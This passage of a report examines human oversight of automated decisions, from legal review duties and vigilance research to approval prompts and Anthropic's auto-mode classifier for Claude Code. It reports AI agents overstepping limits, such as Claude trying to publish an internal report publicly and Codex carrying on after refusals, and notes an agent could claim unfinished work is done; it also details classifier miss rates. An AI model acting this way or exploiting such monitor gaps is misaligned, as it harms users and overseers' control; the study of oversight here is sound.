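The weighting raises a similar problem. Questions about effects on people and the environment carry at most 52 points, while those about the system's data carry 55. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach only 31%, which is also Level II. A real system would almost certainly score points in other areas, but severe harm to the people affected still isn't enough by itself to guarantee them a human decision. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is right, so a new system with no track record can receive a lower score because its effects are unknown.

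Canada avoids the incentive that Article 22 creates. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. A department therefore can't escape the assessment by adding somebody to approve the result.

### Caseload, time and catch rate

If the city doubled the official's quota to 120 files, she would have four minutes for each. Article 14, Article 22 and the 2023 text of Canada's directive set no maximum caseload, minimum time per case or required catch rate. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for biometric matches, which two people must confirm. The larger quota might still be unlawful. A court could find that four minutes per file made her involvement merely token, or that the city had failed to give her the support Article 26 requires.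 But to find out, the family would have to suspect that nobody had read their file properly and then bring a case.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) comes closest to setting limits. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS stresses that it isn't a formal test of compliance. The EDPS asks institutions whether they set a maximum workload per shift for operators, keep them free of other tasks during oversight, and measure results such as the error detection rate. The checklist also includes "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, to protect their judgement and well-being. Article 14 doesn't mention the strain on the overseer, whose protection comes mainly from employment law.

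The EDPS leaves nearly all the figures to the institution. It gives only one number, the example of sampling 10% of decision logs for auditing.

Some of its recommendations also require the same staff time. The EDPS advises having more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, which would include refusing the family aid. If two officials with 60 files each must both read every file, each has 120 to read and four minutes per file. The city would have to hire more officials or replace one slower reading with two hurried ones, and without measured catch rates it couldn't tell whether two hurried readings were better.

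Critics object that an organisation can meet duties like these on paper. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers within an organisation's governance. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion site, distinguishes a record that oversight took place from evidence of how it was carried out. If a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, for example, could the hospital show six months later what was on her screen, how confident the system was and which version of the model she was using? In the city's case, likewise, a log with the official's name beside each refusal would prove that she clicked a button, but not that she had seen any information that could have changed her mind.

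Better logs would help, though they still wouldn't show how many errors a reviewer misses. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) went some way towards this by proposing that departments document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to find problems. But overrides record only the errors that somebody caught, and complaints will reveal only some of the others, mostly when people realise that something went wrong.

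General laws have good reason to leave out fixed numbers. The EDPS holds that oversight should fit the context and be proportionate to the risk, and no single figure could do that for every use. Eight minutes is more than enough to check whether an address matches, but far too little to review a disputed disability claim. A legal minimum of eight minutes could also lead officials to leave easy files open until the time had passed. If the law required a catch rate instead, a deployer could easily meet it by planting obvious errors in the queue.

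This is a convincing case against one number for every system, but deployers should still choose numbers for their own systems and justify them. The city could seed files with realistic errors, measure the catch rate at 40, 60 and 80 files a day, and set the quota below the point where that rate starts to fall. Some other professions already work under numerical caps. A law could require this procedure and an independent check of the seeded files without setting the quota itself.

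The EDPS checklist lists a workload quota and an error detection rate as separate items, so an institution could satisfy both with a quota of 120 files a day and a detection rate of 5%.

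## How does a heavy review load affect accuracy?

Doubling an official's quota from 60 files a day to 120 halves the time she has for each. It can also lower the share of errors she catches in four less obvious ways. Attention may fade over a long stretch of reviewing. People miss errors more often when errors are rare, they tend to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, and they stop responding to warnings that usually turn out to be false. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it comes from laboratory studies.

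### Attention over a long watch

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals, such as a double jump of a pointer on a clock-like dial. They reliably missed more signals after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could restore performance, but urging people to concentrate had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and that about half of it comes in the first 15.

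Psychologists still disagree about what declines when an observer tires. She may become worse at telling targets from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity, or she may see as well as before but want more evidence before she reports anything. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in 1995 and found a substantial average loss of sensitivity (effect size 0.71). Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is an illusion. In an easy task, people already raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more cautious, only their catch rate can fall, and this can be mistaken for lost sensitivity in the statistics.

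To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for other animals, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and only the extra caution remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think dismissing them all is unwarranted. The cause was still unsettled in September 2026, when Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) introduced a new set of papers on it in *Advances in vigilance research*.

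The decline may not appear in real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, they got faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. The paper identifies only four earlier real-world studies, and their results conflict. In one, radar operators looking for submarines got worse after 30 minutes, and another found no decline among 16 operators watching live air traffic.

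Watching Mackworth's dial is more like the job of a human on the loop than that of an official with a stack of files, who can reread a page. The official still gets tired, but there is little reason to assume that her catch rate will fall sharply after half an hour.

### Errors that almost never happen

The evidence on rare errors is stronger. In typical laboratory studies, people search pictures for a target, and the experimenter changes only how often one is present. When targets become rare, the miss rate can rise from about 10% to 30% or 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (effect size 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change.

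Signal detection theory can put numbers on this. Suppose harmful cases give the reviewer, on average, two standard deviations more evidence of harm than harmless ones. That distance, called d′, is her sensitivity, and the amount of evidence at which she stops a case is her criterion. If ten cases in 1,000 are harmful, moving the criterion has this effect:

| Her criterion | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Correct decisions |
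|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the harmless average | about 8 of 10 | 157 of 990 | 84% |
| Two standard deviations above it | 5 of 10 | about 23 of 990 | 97% |

With the stricter criterion, she makes far fewer mistakes overall but misses half of the harmful cases. If her manager rewards accuracy, or complains whenever she holds up a harmless case, it makes sense for her to use the stricter criterion.

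Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

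The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts, and could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. Many reviewers of AI output never get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. Researchers also disagree somewhat about the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

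Improving an AI system can make human reviewers less likely to catch its remaining errors, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who used to find a mistake in every tenth file may find one in every 200 after an upgrade, and she is likely to catch a smaller share of the mistakes even though her skill and workload have not changed. Filtering out harmless cases has the opposite effect, because harmful cases then make up more of what she sees.

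Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only method that helped was interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms. Seeded cases might therefore improve a reviewer's catch rate as well as measure it, but a manager who plants many of them will overestimate how well the reviewer performs without them.

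### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is easiest to see when experimenters plant errors in the machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested diagnostic category, supposedly from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

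The average effect across clinical studies is more modest. *Automation Bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no advice. The software can still be worth having if it is right often enough, because the same readiness to follow it prevents errors when its advice is correct.

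The evidence that busy people rely more on the machine is weaker. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* tested people searching X-ray images with an automated aid. Under time pressure, they searched less of each image and were less accurate, but there was no evidence that they depended more on the aid. Giving the city's official more time should help her read the file properly, but it may do little about her tendency to agree with the proposal she saw first.

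### Warnings that are usually false

Alarm fatigue makes people stop looking for problems, whereas the rarity effect makes them miss problems they are looking for. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), people responded to alarms while doing another task. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true.

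Investigating only as many alarms as are likely to be real is a poor strategy unless people can tell which ones are real. Suppose a filter flags 100 cases and 15 are harmful. A reviewer who investigates 15 of them at random will find about two of the harmful ones and let about 13 through.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software displayed reminders about patients' care. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one, and they were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study was observational, so sicker patients, who set off more reminders, may account for some of the pattern.

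False alarms don't always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined several hundred alerts about aircraft on converging paths. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. This may be because controllers can check an alert against the traffic they are already watching, so they don't need to guess. Checking is much harder for a reviewer who has to open three databases for each flag.

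### Does human review correct risk scores?

In a courtroom or a benefits office, several of these effects may operate at once, and reviewers also have their own biases. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked more than 500 online workers to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Some of the workers also saw a risk score. Those who saw it made better predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. They were also poor judges of how accurate they or the score had been.

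The score raised participants' predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. A company could therefore test an algorithm for fairness, find no problem, and still get discriminatory decisions from the people using it. The participants weren't judges and no one's liberty was at stake, which limits how far the results apply to courts.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge a score, the Public Safety Assessment, for some real arrests and withheld it for others. In preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what arrestees did afterwards. It also had little effect on racial differences, though it may have led to stricter decisions for men whom it rated as risky. Mostly ignoring a score protects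 a judge from automation bias but also limits how much the score can help her.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested the safeguard more directly by having 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on reviewers to protect people's rights, because they usually see one applicant at a time, and a single refusal rarely shows that the system treats a whole group worse.

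### When the review is only a signature

In some organisations, the required review has barely taken place. Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to flag claims for tests and procedures that it did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors were supposed to review these claims before Cigna refused payment on medical grounds. In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors could hardly have reviewed the claims, because 1.2 seconds is too little time to open a patient's file.

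From 2014, job centres in Poland used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could override the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to Scrap Controversial Unemployment Scoring System* (2019) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

As with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the review was careless or the system was usually right. Out of 10,000 jobseekers, clerks would have changed 58 results. That would be every mistake if the system had put only those 58 people in the wrong group, but at most 3% of its mistakes if it had got 2,000 people wrong. To find out which was closer to the truth, the job centres could have had experienced advisers sort a random sample of jobseekers without seeing the score.

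A high override rate does not prove that people are reviewing well. Green and Chen's participants often changed the risk score, and their changes made it less accurate.

### Twice as much code to review

Software companies now have detailed records of what happens when AI gives people more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. A developer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

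Some of that growth came from the wider rise in activity across the company, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain linked to using AI is smaller, a factor of about 1.5. Whatever the cause, the load per reviewer doubled, because the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
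| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the extra pull requests without it.

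Even so, the usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that reviewers caught as many defects as before. Either good code or lenient reviewers could keep the merge rate stable. Reverts include only the defects that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they leave out a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works but that no one on the team understands. The share of reverts can also fall because the total grows, even when reverts increase, and the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. Automated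 review expanded at the same time, so it may have caught errors that people missed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability. The company would have had to plant known bugs to measure the reviewers' catch rate.

In the study, AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The study therefore doesn't show that reviewers gave AI-written code less attention than other code. Reviewers had less attention to give each change because there was much more code of every kind to check.

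Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests in 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, yet those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents may have had simpler tasks, so faster merges don't necessarily mean the review was careless.

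### Professions that cap the work

Under EU regulations, airport screeners may look at X-ray images of baggage for 20 minutes at a stretch, after which they must take a ten-minute break or rotate to another task. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes the limit as a precaution without clear empirical support. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) reports a simulation in which security officers screened images for an hour. Officers who took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes performed no better than those who worked straight through.

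The same research group then ran a four-month field study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). One group of screeners kept to the usual 20 minutes, while the other could continue for up to an hour and stop whenever they chose. In a newsletter, CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, concluded that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades. This result does not justify a compulsory 40 minutes, because the screeners who felt tired could stop.

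American laboratories cap the number of cases instead. Cytology screeners examine samples, such as cervical smears, under a microscope for abnormal cells. Most samples are normal, but a missed cancer can be fatal. The federal rule allows each person at most 100 slides in 24 hours, as quoted in a comment to regulators by ASCT (2012), a professional society for these screeners. A screener who reviews 100 slides in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each. In August 2026, New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a limit of 80 gynecologic slides over no less than eight hours, or six minutes each.

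The US Food and Drug Administration allowed a higher cap for screeners who use certain imaging devices, which pick out the parts of a slide that a person should examine. The limit was 200 slides a day with one device and 170 with another, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. At 200 slides, a screener has less than two and a half minutes for each, including any she examines by hand. Whether that is safe depends on how often the device misses abnormal cells, because she may never look at the rest of the slide.

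One screener may start missing abnormal cells at 60 slides while another is still accurate at 90, so a ceiling of 100 doesn't guarantee a good catch rate. The federal rule accounts for this by forbidding laboratories to use the 100 slides as a performance target. It also requires a supervisor to set a limit for each screener based on the screener's performance and to reassess it at least every six months.

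## What happens when people approve the actions of AI agents?

American cytology screeners are allowed to examine at most 100 slides a day. Programmers who supervise AI agents can face as many decisions, but have no daily limit. According to Anthropic, developers who use Claude Code have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day when responding to permission prompts, often in the middle of other work.

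### Why one request produces so many prompts

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, such as running a command. The software around the model carries it out and passes back the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. A permission prompt shows the user the proposed action and pauses the loop until she allows or refuses it. If she refuses, the model usually looks for another way to do the task.

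According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), when Claude Code's prompts are on, it needs approval to run commands, edit files and read files outside the folder where it started. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix the way an invoice program handles dates. It edits two files, runs the tests, installs a missing package, edits one of the files again and reruns the tests. Her one request has produced six prompts, all for harmless actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a software practitioner says such prompts defeat the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

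Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of prompts therefore doesn't cover the many commands that run without a prompt. When Claude Code describes what it intends to do and asks for approval, users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions.

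### An experiment with 1,053 testers

An approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands people would stop, so Anthropic tested this in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

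Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that allows or blocks actions. It published the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped, and the other figures were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
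| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least effective where a second check would have helped most. In practice, the gain might be even smaller, because people who know that software has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

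Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures for testers come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of that command at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

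Anthropic ran this study on its own product and has a commercial interest in letting agents work longer without interruption. The testers were doing a paid exercise, not their own work, so they had much less reason to stop a destructive command than a programmer who would lose a month of her own work. The published results also omit false alarms, so they don't show how many safe commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

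The experiment is good evidence that clicking "approve" out of habit provides very little protection. It doesn't show how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer would catch if she knew the system and had time to read.

Anthropic's data from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a language model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be smaller without auto mode being any safer.

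The classifier did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

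In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is arguably a step backwards, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

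### What outside tests add

There is little independent evidence on auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against artificial attacks in a pilot with Anthropic, which used some of the results to improve the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether outsiders could turn the agent against its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguard off, so the result is weak evidence that auto mode adds protection. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with other systems, but runs the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, a rival company's model, so it doesn't test the combination that Anthropic measured.

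An independent study of everyday tasks found no comparable advantage for automated review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review each one. A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

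The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. People who approved every action blocked about 20 percentage points more than that group, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than that group. The difference of about six points between the people and the automated reviewer is probably too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

Yan's results differ greatly from those of Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were also very different. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, about actions described in ordinary language, and more than a third were unwanted. By contrast, a programmer may see one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones. The two studies also used different automated reviewers.

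Standing rules failed mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up.

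### How tiered approval works

Auto mode sorts actions into tiers to reduce the number of decisions. Claude Code can read and search files without review because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the programmer can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands and anything that affects files outside the project.

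The classifier first runs a quick check on each of these actions. This check errs towards blocking, and in Anthropic's test it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check re-examines only the flagged actions. It reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases of overreach from about 7% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in return for far fewer interruptions.

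Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence the decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. She may not have looked at the task for an hour by then, and she will have to work out what the agent was trying to do before she can judge its next step.

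Refusing an action can also leave it unclear what the user has forbidden. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether this went against his refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file might be happy for it to get the password elsewhere, or might not want it to use the password at all. Users can't indicate which they mean if the prompt offers only "allow" and "deny".

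OpenAI used a different set of tiers for Operator, its web-browsing agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites, such as email, its "watch mode" required the user to supervise it actively. This puts a person on the loop when a mistake could be especially damaging, but the user can have the page open and be looking at the screen without noticing that the agent has picked the wrong recipient.

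### What people notice in an agent's work

A permission prompt covers one action, but users often have to judge a longer piece of work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct saving.

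The second study tested three ways of presenting finished work. Participants saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, or a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The list took the longest to use. This ranking is tentative because each format was tested on different tasks.

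In the third study, the researchers compared Magentic-UI's usual display with a new one built around such a list. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one. Judging by the averages in the paper, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have falsely reassured participants. The samples were too small for precise estimates, but there was no sign that the new display helped people find more errors.

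People can also check an agent's work actively and still miss important problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two, it had an error they didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

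Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors with usable results. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Most misses happened even though participants had checked the work. They did at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could have exposed the error in only 35.

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, though, participants exposed an error but didn't recognise it.

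Feedback may have improved participants' checks. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% in the next round, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. But their tests were more often relevant to the task, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

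A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. The overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one.

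Software practitioners describe their own reviewing more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

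They also reported paying more attention to riskier requests, with 77% saying they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it helps only if they recognise which requests are dangerous. Deadlines can also undermine it. One interviewee said he read nothing when he had three hours to deliver his work.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system that learns from a user's past approvals could mistake her fatigue for a preference. If she has allowed the same kind of command 40 times, she may trust it, or she may have stopped reading the requests. If she has stopped reading, the system could permanently allow that kind of command because she was tired.

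### Do experienced users give up control?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%.

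Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users may be steering the work well and still miss a dangerous command, particularly if it takes effect before they see it. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

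An agent can also involve people by stopping to ask them questions. The Decoder reports that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before acting in 11%. Choosing well between approaches is often easier for a user than judging whether to approve an unfamiliar command. But an agent that wrongly classifies an action as permitted won't stop to ask, so an outside check is still needed.

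### Plans, steps or results?

None of these studies directly compares how well people catch errors in an agent's plans, steps and results, but the evidence suggests that each kind of review catches different mistakes.

People can read a plan before the agent does any damage, and it concerns what they want done, which they usually understand. The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code users engage with plans. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers this way, since many may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

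A plan can't cover everything that happens later. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A plan to upload the report would have looked reasonable, and reviewing the result would have been too late to keep the report private. The company needed a check on the attempt to publish, which the classifier provided.

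Checking every step doesn't require a person. The testers' 13.6% catch rate is a strong argument against relying on routine human approval, but asking for approval at a few well-chosen points may still be useful. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming work at intermediate points to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake might force them to start again. This preference isn't evidence of how many errors people catch, though.

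Reviewing results works best when the user can undo the work and test it against something other than the agent's own account. In Claude Code, a second model can judge whether the agent has reached a goal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this evaluator can't run commands or read files and sees only what the agent has put into the conversation. "All tests in this folder pass" is a good goal because the test output appears in the conversation, while "Finish the project" is a poor one because the agent could satisfy it just by claiming to have finished. Human reviewers have a similar problem if they read only the agent's summary.

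For the invoice program, the programmer could read the plan and tell the agent which files and systems to leave alone. Software could check the edits and test runs, and stop for her approval before any command that changes live payment records. At the end, she could test the program with a few due dates of her own, such as 29 February and New Year's Day, instead of rerunning the agent's examples. She would have three things to examine carefully and no routine prompts to click through. This would still fail if the software didn't recognise a command that changes live payment records, because she would never see it.

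## How can a system choose which cases a person sees?

When software asks a programmer for approval only before certain commands, whoever wrote its rules has already chosen what the programmer will see. Services that handle thousands of cases usually choose which ones to show using a score that is supposed to reflect each case's risk. More elaborate methods also account for the reviewer's skill at each kind of case, available time and fatigue.

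### A threshold on the risk score

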